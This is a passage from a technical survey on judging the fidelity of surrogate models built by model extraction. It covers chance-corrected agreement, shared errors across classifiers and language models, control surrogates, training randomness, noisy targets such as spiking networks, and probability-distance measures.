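| Model B | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 |

For A and B, o is 0.61 and e is 0.505, so CAPA is 0.21. For B compared with itself, o is 0.55 and e is the same, so CAPA is 0.09. With B as the target, model A would score higher than a perfect copy of B. A study that uses CAPA to measure fidelity should also report the target's score against itself. Preferably, it should also report the hard-label version, which gives any two identical models a score of 1 as long as they make at least one mistake.

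### Some inputs are hard for every model

Accuracy corrections usually assume that a model is equally likely to err on every input. In practice, models err more often on some images than on others, and different models tend to err on the same ones.

A small change to the CIFAR-10 calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose both models make errors only on the same 1,000 difficult images out of 10,000. The target gets 42.5% of these wrong and the surrogate 67.1%, so their overall accuracies are unchanged. Each difficult image also has one especially likely wrong label, such as "dog" for a blurry cat, and a model that errs predicts this label 80% of the time. The models are otherwise independent.

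Both now err on about 285 images, since 0.425 × 0.671 is 0.285. When both err, they choose the same label with probability about 0.645, mostly because both choose the tempting one. They therefore share about 184 mistakes, compared with three under the simpler assumptions. Overall agreement is 93.7%, and CAPA on hard labels is 0.41. The real surrogate, which learned from the target's answers, scored 93.99% and 0.44. This example uses invented numbers, but it shows that two unconnected models could produce nearly the published result.

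Real classifiers share many errors. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports that when two networks are trained separately on a ten-class task, the number of errors they share can exceed 35% of the average number they make. For the CIFAR-10 pair, which averages 548 errors per 10,000 images, 35% would be about 192 shared errors, well inside the range of 70 to 247.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that pairs of classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, are also both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than independent errors would imply. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives an average accuracy of 75.6% for 66 such classifiers. At that accuracy, two classifiers with independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 63% of images.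 The actual figure would then be about 88%, which is an error consistency of 0.68 without any copying.

The less accurate of two ImageNet models also rarely classifies an image correctly when the better one gets it wrong. Among the 66 classifiers, this never happened on more than 9% of images, and for 76% of the pairs it happened on less than 5%. If errors were independent, it would happen on about 18% of images for two models of average accuracy. So we should expect a positive chance-corrected score from almost any two competent classifiers, but we can't calculate how large it should be from their overall accuracies alone.

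### A second surrogate from an independent target

It is better to measure the agreement of unconnected models than to assume it. Stanton and colleagues do this with a control that anyone who can train a second target can reproduce:

1. Train a second target independently, with the same design and the same kind of data as the original.
2. Build a control surrogate from the second target, using exactly the procedure that produced the real surrogate.
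3. Compare both surrogates with the original target on the same inputs.

The control surrogate is not trained on the original target's predictions, but it shares everything else with the real surrogate, including the architecture, the training procedure and the tendency to do worse on certain images. Like the reference predictor in Target-Model Skill, it sets the baseline. Only the amount by which the real surrogate agrees with the target more than the control does is evidence that the real surrogate learned something specific to the target.

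Stanton and colleagues used this control in their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They found that the control surrogates often agreed with the original target nearly as well as the surrogates that had been trained to imitate it. The best training recipe reached 86% agreement when the target was an ensemble of five networks, and much of that figure evidently reflects what any well-trained network of this kind would answer. (Stanton and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement mainly to difficulties in optimisation.)

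The comparison is fair only if the control is about as accurate as the real surrogate. Otherwise the lead may come from accuracy, as with the 55% and 75% models. Both surrogates are compared with the same target on the same inputs, so McNemar's test can show whether the lead is larger than expected by chance. Training several independent targets also helps, because a single one might be unusually similar to the original or unusually different from it.

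Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, ran controlled comparisons on a much larger scale, with 4,189 trained models for images, sound and text. One control started from the same initial weights as the target but was trained on the examples in a different order. The other was distilled in the usual way, but from a dummy target that gave every class the same probability. They counted knowledge as transferred only if, on most of their similarity measures, the distilled surrogate resembled the target significantly more than both controls did.

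By this standard, distillation transferred something in some settings, but the effect was often marginal and varied between datasets. The dummy target often produced the largest gains in accuracy. Better accuracy after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has learned the target's particular behaviour.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also split agreement according to whether the target was right:

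Δ_right = agreement of the surrogate − agreement of the control, on inputs the target gets right

Δ_wrong = the same difference, on inputs the target gets wrong

When the transfer was substantial, distillation usually raised agreement more on the target's mistakes (Δ_wrong) than on its correct predictions (Δ_right). The paper describes this as a safety concern because a surrogate may inherit errors disproportionately. But part of the asymmetry is probably arithmetic. In the CIFAR-10 example, any control as accurate as the surrogate must already match the target on at least 93% of the images that the target gets right. Copying can therefore add at most seven percentage points of agreement on those images, but it could add dozens on the target's mistakes. For the same reason, the target's mistakes are the best place to look for copying, and Δ_wrong is often a more sensitive test than the lead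 in overall agreement.

An investigator who suspects a competitor of copying a commercial model usually can't repeat the target's training. Existing models for the same task can instead serve as controls if they are about as accurate as the suspect model. Their training data matter too, because a suspect model trained on the same public dataset as the target might share more of the target's mistakes than controls trained on other data, even if its developer never queried the target.

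### Shared mistakes among language models

Separately developed language models share mistakes often enough that a simple baseline would suggest copying. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

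| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Almost every pair of models exceeded the expected rate, including all pairs on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate pairs also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these links. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. A baseline measured on older models may therefore be too low for newer, more capable ones.

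The expected rates in the table assume that models that err are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Suppose instead that a question has three wrong options, and that three-quarters of the models that err choose one of them, a common misconception, while an eighth choose each of the other two. Two unconnected models that both err would then choose the same option with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%. A similarly tempting option on each question would be enough to explain the 60% on HELM.

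Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, address this by estimating the chance of coincidence question by question. They put questions from ten benchmark families to 38 models, five times each. For every pair of models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to calculate how often two erring models choose the same answer to a given question. The average over questions, h, then enters the baseline. If the pair's error rates are p and q, the expected rate of identical wrong answers, among cases where at least one of the two is wrong, is

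[ pq / (p + q − pq) ] · h

With error rates of 20% and 30%, the fraction in brackets is 0.136. If wrong answers were spread evenly over three options, h would be 1/3 and the baseline would be 4.5%. With an h of 0.6, the baseline is 8.2%. The higher h corrects for tempting wrong answers, but the fraction in brackets still uses each model's overall error rate, so it treats failures as independent across questions, although models tend to fail on the same hard ones.

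Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, add question difficulty to the baseline. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(a_i·θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability and d_i describes how easy the item is. The factor a_i measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the baseline can also account for tempting wrong answers. Jo and colleagues subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured how strongly these differences correlated across models. On data from the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

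This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models whose similarity is in question. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models appeared independent because questions they all got wrong counted as hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of those questions were easier than they had seemed, and revealed the correlation among OpenAI's models. Similarly, random forests that predicted people's incomes seemed independent until the researchers added other kinds of classifier.

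Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. In the extreme case, the baseline assigns each model its own probability of success on each question. If these probabilities are all 0 or 1 and match the actual results, the baseline explains all the agreement. An investigator should therefore fix the baseline before looking at the suspect, and keep the target's known copies and close relatives out of the pool, because a pool full of copies would make the target's peculiar mistakes look like the result of difficult questions.

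Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. Gorbett and colleagues express the rate at which two models both accept a false claim in terms of their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂) )

One comparison used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another type of classifier they rose slightly. Models from other companies are usable controls, but they share enough errors that an investigator still has to measure the baseline.

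### When high agreement is evidence of copying

A high raw agreement score is strong evidence of copying when the target is often wrong. For example, the recovered copy of the CIFAR-10 network with 29.2% accuracy matched its target on every test image. Two models of that accuracy with independent errors would agree on about 14% of images. Images that are hard for both models might raise this figure considerably, but they could hardly lead two separately trained networks to give the same wrong labels on more than 7,000 images.

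When the target is accurate, a high fidelity score is little evidence of where the surrogate came from. A fidelity of 98.5% is unremarkable for two models that are each 99% accurate. It still shows that one model can replace the other on these inputs with few label changes, which may be all an engineer compressing a model needs to know. Someone alleging theft needs more evidence, such as the surrogate matching the target clearly more often than good controls do on inputs the target gets wrong.

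Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers so often that even a rough baseline is enough. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, all but about four. Two closely related Llama models from Meta reached only 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models, but agreement this high is hard to explain without some common source.

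Label agreement can't show why two models make the same predictions. One model might have been trained on the other's outputs, or both might derive from the same earlier model. Label agreement is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which model came first. To establish which model was copied, an investigator needs other evidence, such as query logs or dated versions of both models.

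## How much agreement is attainable when training or the target is random

A surrogate often falls short of 100% fidelity even when its builder has plenty of suitable data. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two surrogates trained on the same target outputs usually disagree on some inputs, and on those inputs at least one of them must disagree with the target. Some targets are also random and may label the same photograph "cat" on one query and "dog" on the next. In both cases we can estimate how high fidelity could have been, which makes a result such as 94% easier to judge.

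### Ten surrogates from one set of answers

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of random training on their Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier. They assumed the surrogate's builder knows exactly how the target was trained. They labelled a dataset with the target's answers and trained ten surrogates on it in each of four settings. The settings differed in whether the surrogate started from the target's random initial weights and whether it saw the training examples in the same random order as the target.

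| Shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial examples | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Order of examples | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The adversarial examples were test images with each pixel made brighter or darker by 25 out of 255 levels, whichever increased the target's error.

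Sharing only one source of randomness didn't raise agreement. Sharing both raised it by about six points on the adversarial and uniform inputs, but only 0.3 points on test images, no more than the differences among the other three settings. According to Jagielski and colleagues, the only randomness left in the last row comes from the graphics processor, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently.

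Rounding errors can matter this much because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 in each of seven settings. Each setting varied a different source of randomness or a combination of sources. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images in every setting. Randomness in the graphics software alone produced 10.5% disagreement, although in one test it changed the result of a single operation by just 0.003%.

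Summers and Dinneen then trained two networks identically, except that they changed one weight in one of them by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the training data, the networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85%. Both were about 90% accurate by the end, but repeated trials showed that such a change produces roughly as much variation between networks as any other source of randomness. Anything that affects the weights sets off the same instability, so removing one source of randomness while leaving another achieves little. Single-layer networks, however, stay close to their original course of training after such a change, so a linear surrogate doesn't have this problem.

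Small changes matter most at the start of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other randomness and found that changing a single weight early on reliably made two runs diverge, while the same change later did not. Summers and Dinneen found that the effect of randomness declined more slowly. When they introduced it only after 50 of 500 passes through the data, final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start. However, they left the randomness on for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once. Either way, a surrogate that starts from the target's initial weights begins training when small differences grow most.

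The typicality experiment showed that surrogates disagree mainly on unusual images. If agreement is close to 100% on the more typical half of the test set and 93.4% overall, it is only about 87% on the other half. One of the two best predictors of agreement was how far an image has to change before a model relabels it. This makes sense because an image far from the boundary between two classes keeps its label when retraining moves the boundary slightly.

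Jagielski and colleagues advise comparing the 93.4% agreement with the classifier's accuracy of about 90%. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two networks trained in the same way on CIFAR-10 disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's networks fit this rule, with 90.0% accuracy and 10.7% disagreement. By this rule, two clothing classifiers trained separately on true labels would agree on about 90% of images, so learning from the target's answers may have added only three or four points. The rule is rough because it depends on the networks' probabilities being well calibrated, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. A control surrogate built from an independent target gives a better baseline.

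### Whether 93.4% is a limit

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even someone with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. This limit may apply to the training procedure they repeated, but it doesn't apply to surrogates in general.

It is also unclear what the figure measures. Jagielski and colleagues write that they measured agreement among the ten surrogates, yet they present the results as fidelity to the target. If the 93.4% is fidelity, it is simply the score of this procedure. If it is agreement among the surrogates, it implies a higher limit. Suppose two surrogates agree with each other on a share q of the inputs. Both can match the target there, but on the remaining 1 − q at most one of them can. Their two fidelities therefore add up to at most 2q + (1 − q), and

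average fidelity ≤ (1 + q)/2

When q is 0.934, the limit is 96.7%. This limit holds for any target, and computing it requires no target queries beyond those used to train the surrogates.

Other methods have exceeded 93.4% fidelity. In preliminary experiments on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues themselves raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5% by training the surrogate to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. Few services return gradients, but the 95% baseline was already above the supposed limit. Recovering the weights directly avoids random training and can reach 100% fidelity on small networks. For decision trees, Khouna and colleagues reached perfect fidelity by reconstructing the target's branches.

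A surrogate builder could also train several surrogates and average their outputs. When Summers and Dinneen averaged two of their CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy rose by about 1.8 points. They didn't test agreement with a target, but averaging should raise agreement too if the surrogates' deviations from the target are partly random.

### Surrogates that disagree with the target on their own training inputs

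Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause of low fidelity by ruling out explanations one at a time. They began with an easy case, a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images and 84% to 86% accurate. They distilled it into a network of the same design, using 60,000 MNIST images and up to about 700,000 more from a related dataset. With enough images, the surrogate agreed with the target on over 99% of test images. Since the target was wrong on at least 14% of them, the surrogate must have repeated more than nine in ten of its mistakes. Random initial weights alone therefore don't prevent near-perfect agreement.

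The same approach failed on CIFAR-100 with a 56-layer network. Agreement between a single target and a surrogate of the same design stayed below 80%, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images. Even with an ensemble of five networks as the target, their best result was the 86% mentioned earlier. Larger datasets and text gave similar results:

| Task | One network as target | Three networks | Five networks |
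|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 85.5% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 86.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% |

Larger ensembles were easier to match, even though the surrogate was always a single network. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging the members' predictions smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. Averaging probably also removes some of the quirks each network picks up from its own training run, which are the hardest part of a target to learn.

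The surrogate's size could not be the main obstacle, because a network can exactly represent another with the same design. Roughly doubling the surrogate's depth raised agreement by at most two to three points, and a different type of network did no better. The best way of altering the images gained about 1.5 points over ordinary crops and flips. Distilling on images that the target had never seen gave about 85% agreement at best.

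With 50,000 synthetic images in the distillation data, the surrogate matched its target on only 95% of the inputs it had trained on. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the images lowered agreement on the training inputs to 60%. Yet these heavily altered images led to better agreement on test images than some milder alterations did. A surrogate needs varied inputs to learn how the target behaves on other inputs, but more variety makes the target's answers harder to fit.

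To study this failure, Stanton and colleagues distilled a 20-layer network into another of the same design. They first replaced batch normalisation, a common component that stores running averages of the data, because it can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. After 300 passes through the data, the surrogate agreed with the target on 78.95% of the training inputs. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement reached 83.3%. Using another training algorithm lowered agreement. Starting from the target's initial weights barely changed test agreement, which was 77.1% compared with 77.2% from random ones. In the clothing experiment, sharing the initial weights alone also brought no gain.

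What did work was starting near the target's *final* weights. They set the surrogate's starting weights to

λ · (target's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

When λ was 0.25 or less, training settled on a solution that disagreed substantially with the target. At 0.375, the surrogate reached nearly 100% agreement. Training is like walking downhill in a landscape with many valleys, where height measures how badly the surrogate fits the target's answers. The target's weights lie at the bottom of one valley. A surrogate that starts far away ends up in another, higher valley, and more training doesn't get it out.

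This result explains the shortfall, but most surrogate builders can't use it to raise agreement because they don't have the target's final weights. Targets adapted from a public model may be an exception, and Jagielski and colleagues note that image classifiers are often made this way. A surrogate can start from the same public model, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable, so assuming high fidelity is risky even for these targets.

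In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of data affects fidelity. They gave surrogates between 2% and 100% of the target's training data and compared each with a control of the same design trained on the true labels. Distillation helped most when data were scarce. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy by 25 points with a tenth of the data, but by only 2 points with all of it. The surrogates that gained most in accuracy also gained most in fidelity, which Lanzillotta and colleagues take as a reason to revise Stanton and colleagues' view that fidelity and accuracy are only loosely connected. Part of this correlation is unsurprising, since a surrogate that becomes much more accurate will usually agree more often with an accurate target. Fidelity still fell short of 100% at every dataset size.

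### Targets that answer at random

So far the target has given the same answer each time. Some targets don't, either because their design involves chance or because their operators add randomness to make copying harder. Write p_c(x) for the probability that one query with input x returns class c. The *output consistency* of the target is how often it returns its own most frequent label, averaged over the input distribution D:

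C = E[ max_c p_c(x) ],  with x ∼ D

No surrogate can have a higher expected label agreement than this if we compare it with one answer per input. Suppose the surrogate answers c with probability q_c(x), and its random choices are independent of the target's. The two labels match with probability

Σ q_c(x) · p_c(x) ≤ max_c p_c(x) · Σ q_c(x) = max_c p_c(x)

The last step holds because the surrogate's probabilities sum to 1. Averaging over inputs gives the limit C. A surrogate reaches this limit by always predicting the target's most likely label for each input. A deterministic target has a consistency of 1, so perfect agreement is possible.

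An exact copy of a random target can score below this limit. Suppose the target answers "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4, and an exact copy samples its answers independently. Both answer "cat" on 36% of queries and "dog" on 16%, so they agree on 52%. A surrogate that always answers "cat" agrees with the target on 60% of queries, even though it never answers "dog". Label agreement is therefore a bad way to choose between these two surrogates if the goal is to reproduce the target's randomness.

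The same arithmetic applies to the target's agreement with itself. Anyone can measure this *self-agreement* by sending each input twice and counting how often the two labels match. On a single input, its expected value is Σ p_c², or 52% in the example, so it isn't the highest score a surrogate can get. But it does bracket that score. The sum of squares is at most max p_c, because every term p_c² is at most max p_c times p_c. It is also at least (max p_c)², because that is one of its terms. With S as the average self-agreement over all inputs, it follows that

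S ≤ C ≤ √S

If a target repeats its own label on 90% of inputs, the best possible surrogate would score somewhere between 90% and 94.9%.

Narrowing this range takes more repeats, but the obvious estimate from them is too high. This estimate is the share of K answers to the same input that give the most frequent label, and chance partly determines which label that is. If two labels are equally likely, the true consistency is 0.5, yet the estimate averages 0.69 with five answers and 0.58 with 25. One can correct for this by picking the most frequent label from all answers except one and checking it against the answer left out. The left-out answer doesn't affect the choice, so this estimate is on average no higher than the true value.

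Researchers who compare models with people face the same problem because people also disagree, and they call the limit a noise ceiling. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates an upper estimate from all participants' judgements and a lower one that leaves out the participant being predicted. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows that such limits are uncertain when each input has few answers. In a dataset of emotions in text with about 3.4 annotators per item, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the estimator. Inoshita also notes that agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on a model's performance, for the same reason that the constant answer "cat" beats the exact copy.

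### Spiking networks

In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) used output consistency to find out why one type of random target appeared hard to copy. The targets were spiking networks that randomly converted each image into pulses over ten time steps, so a pixel at 30% brightness would produce three pulses on average but sometimes two or five. The same image could therefore receive different labels.

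They compared spiking targets with conventional ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using four attacks. Each attack began with 100 real images and created further queries by altering them, up to a total of 102,400, and the targets returned only hard labels. All surrogates were conventional networks. Moshruba and Parsa estimated output consistency from 25 answers per input:

| Dataset | Consistency on test images | Consistency on uniform inputs |
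|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.636 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.959 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.809 | 0.547 |

On uniform inputs, surrogates agreed less often with spiking targets than with conventional ones in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. Across all 12, agreement was 0.191 lower on average for spiking targets. Moshruba and Parsa then divided each spiking target's agreement score by the target's consistency, so that 1 means the highest attainable agreement. This reduced the average gap to 0.039, so most of the spiking targets' apparent resistance came from their noisy answers.

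The average of 0.039 combines very different results, though. On CIFAR-10, three of the attacks still left gaps of 0.19 to 0.33 after the correction, while with the fourth, the spiking target's surrogate scored 0.54 higher. Without that combination, the average gap would have fallen from 0.229 to 0.091. The correction also inflates the scores of poor surrogates. If the target predicts "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4, a surrogate that always predicts "dog" gets 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, despite never predicting the most likely label. Comparing the surrogate with the target's most frequent label over many repeats would avoid this.

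On test images, surrogates usually matched both types of target about equally well, but they were much less useful for attacking the spiking ones. Moshruba and Parsa used each surrogate to make adversarial examples aimed at particular wrong classes, then counted how often the target also predicted the intended class. In the strongest attack on Fashion-MNIST, test agreement was 0.807 for the conventional target and 0.792 for the spiking one, but 53.7% of the adversarial examples worked on the conventional target and only 21.5% on the spiking one. These attacks require the surrogate to have the correct class on the other side of each decision boundary, and noisy training labels make that harder to learn.

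An attacker can remove much of the noise by repeating queries. When Moshruba and Parsa sent each MNIST input five times and kept the most common label, the success rate of one attack rose from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as the 11.4% for the conventional target. This took five times as many queries per label. They didn't try repeated queries with the strongest attack, which had the largest gap in success rate between the two targets.

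Extra queries without repetition helped much less. In two attacks on MNIST, agreement with the conventional target on test images kept rising, to at least 0.96. With the spiking target, agreement in one of these attacks peaked at 0.896 after 12,800 queries and then declined, possibly because noisy labels accumulated. The target's consistency on test images was 0.997, so the limit derived above can't explain this peak. Repeating queries didn't raise test agreement either, and Moshruba and Parsa don't determine the cause.

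Several features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. Each dataset had only one target of each type, and agreement on uniform inputs varied by up to 0.18 between runs. The surrogates had the same design as the conventional targets but not the spiking ones, which may have made the spiking targets harder to copy. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some inputs contained negative pixel values, which the spiking networks treated as zero and the surrogates did not. On CIFAR-10, extraction largely failed for both types of target. The earlier result in which agreement was higher on random inputs than on test images came from one of these failed attacks, on the conventional target.

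### Two measurements to report with the score

A fidelity score is easier to interpret alongside the target's self-agreement and the results of several retrained surrogates. Suppose a surrogate matches a target on 84% of 10,000 inputs, and the target gives the same label 85% of the time when we send it every input twice. The highest attainable score is then between 85% and 92.2%. Sending the target a random 1,000 of the inputs 25 times each might narrow this to about 89%. The surrogate would then be about 5 points below the best possible score. If the target always gave the same label for the same input, the best possible score would be 100%, and the surrogate would be 16 points below it.

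Next, we train four more surrogates with new random seeds. Their scores show how much the 84% depends on the seed, and their agreement with one another helps explain the shortfall. If they agree on 97% of inputs but each matches the target on only 84%, they make mostly the same errors, so averaging them would help little. If they agree on only 80%, much of the error is random and averaging might reduce it. Retraining on the same answers requires no new target queries, but it doesn't measure the effect of randomness in those answers. If the target is random, we need fresh answers for each run to support a claim about the extraction method.

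Retraining also shows which individual answers to trust. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted a chest X-ray classifier with about 96% fidelity. They then made 5,000 variants of the surrogate at each of ten settings by randomly switching off some of its neurons. Each variant disagreed with the original surrogate on at most 4.35% of images, but for 30% to 74% of images, depending on the attack and the setting, at least one variant gave a different label.

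Those percentages are less alarming than they sound, because 5,000 variants give many chances for disagreement. If each had an independent one-in-5,000 chance of changing the label of a given image, at least one would change it 63% of the time. The variants are also not separately trained surrogates, and Baltz and colleagues extracted only one target per dataset. Retraining the surrogate a few times is a more useful check. If five surrogates with equal fidelity split three to two on a patient's X-ray, none of them reliably predicts the target's label for that X-ray.

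## Comparing more than the top label

Label agreement records only whether two models put the same class first. Suppose a target gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and "dog" 0.49. A surrogate that returns 0.99 and 0.01 counts as a match, while one that returns 0.49 and 0.51 counts as a mismatch, although each of its probabilities is off by only 0.02. The second surrogate is the better copy for anyone who uses the probabilities. If the classes were "fraud" and "legitimate", and a bank blocked payments with a fraud probability above 0.9, the first surrogate would block a payment that the target lets through.

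The table scores both surrogates with the most common alternatives, using natural logarithms. For every measure below top-2 overlap, lower values mean closer agreement.

| Measure | Surrogate returns 0.99, 0.01 | Surrogate returns 0.49, 0.51 | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 to 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler, target first | 1.57 | 0.0008 | 0 to ∞ |
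| Kullback–Leibler, surrogate first | 0.62 | 0.0008 | 0 to ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.188 | 0.0002 | 0 to 0.693 |
| Hellinger | 0.468 | 0.014 | 0 to 1 |
| Squared probability difference | 0.230 | 0.0004 | 0 to 1 |
| Difference in logit gap | 4.56 | 0.08 | 0 to ∞ |

### Measures on class outputs

*Top-k overlap* is the share of the target's k most probable classes that are also among the surrogate's k most probable. It suits a target whose users see a short list of suggestions, such as five possible species for a photographed plant. The value of k should be small compared with the number of classes K, because two random lists of k classes share k/K of their entries on average, and with two classes top-2 overlap is always 1.

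Comparing the whole ranking of classes is usually too strict. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared a house-number classifier with control models trained on the same examples in a different order. The controls gave the same top label as the classifier on 95.5% of test images, but about 70% of the positions in their rankings held a different class from the classifier's. Many of those classes probably had tiny probabilities, so their order hardly mattered.

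A surrogate can also reproduce every ranking and still have the wrong confidence, as *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out for distilled models. If the target returns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three labels, a surrogate that returns 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 ranks them in the same order but gives the top label a much lower probability.

*Total variation* adds up the differences between the probabilities and halves the sum:

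TV(f, g) = ½ · Σ |f_c − g_c|

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of classes. If it is 0.02, the models differ by at most two percentage points on "cat", "cat or dog" and every other combination. It is a good default when decisions depend on probability thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues reported it alongside label agreement. Their copies of two-class logistic regressions matched every tested label and had an average total variation distance below 10⁻⁹, which is much stronger evidence of a near-exact copy than the labels alone.

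The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the first model's probability:

KL(f‖g) = Σ f_c · log(f_c / g_c)

The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the class that occurred. If classes occurred with the target's probabilities, forecasting with the surrogate's probabilities instead of the target's would raise the expected log loss by KL(f‖g). KL with the target first is therefore a natural choice when the surrogate's probabilities will serve as forecasts.

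KL depends on the order of the two models. With the target first, it is large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to a class that the target gives a meaningful probability, and infinite when the surrogate gives that class a probability of 0. With the surrogate first, it mainly penalises probability on classes to which the target gives almost none, so it is more lenient towards overconfidence. In the table, the overconfident surrogate scores 1.57 with the target first and 0.62 with the surrogate first. This leniency can also affect training, where minimising the surrogate-first version alone makes distilled language models overconfident, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). Stanton and colleagues report the target-first version, which is the better default for measuring fidelity.

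The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JS) compares each model with their average, m = (f + g)/2:

JS(f, g) = ½ · KL(f‖m) + ½ · KL(g‖m)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric, and it stays finite because m, the average of the two models' distributions, is zero only where both models give zero. JS is therefore convenient when neither model is the natural reference, or when some probabilities are zero. Software can still mishandle the zeros. Mason-Williams and colleagues list an infinite average JS for two groups of networks that classified city sounds, although the true value can't exceed log 2, or about 0.693.

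The *Hellinger distance* works with square roots:

H(f, g) = √( 1 − Σ √(f_c · g_c) )

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which makes it sensitive to changes in small probabilities. In a two-class problem, raising one class's probability from 0 to 0.01 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.071, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 gives 0.007. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases. Hellinger distance is useful when the difference between zero probability and a small probability matters, for example when one class is a rare disease.

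The *squared probability difference* is the measure that Burger averages. For two classes, let f and g be the probabilities of the first class, and let Y be 1 if that class occurs and 0 otherwise. The *Brier loss* of a forecast is its squared distance from Y. If Y is 1 with probability f, then

E[(g − Y)²] − E[(f − Y)²] = (g² − 2fg + f) − (f² − 2f² + f) = (g − f)²

The squared difference is thus the surrogate's excess Brier loss, just as KL is its excess log loss. For the surrogate that returns 0.99, the expected Brier loss is 0.480, compared with 0.250 for the target. Unlike KL, the squared difference stays finite even when the surrogate badly misjudges an input. Both measures treat the target's probabilities as correct, so they penalize even a surrogate that is better calibrated than its target.

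*Logits* are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparing two models' logits requires first subtracting each model's average logit or using only the gaps between classes. In the example, the target's gap is log(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04, and the overconfident surrogate's is log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60.

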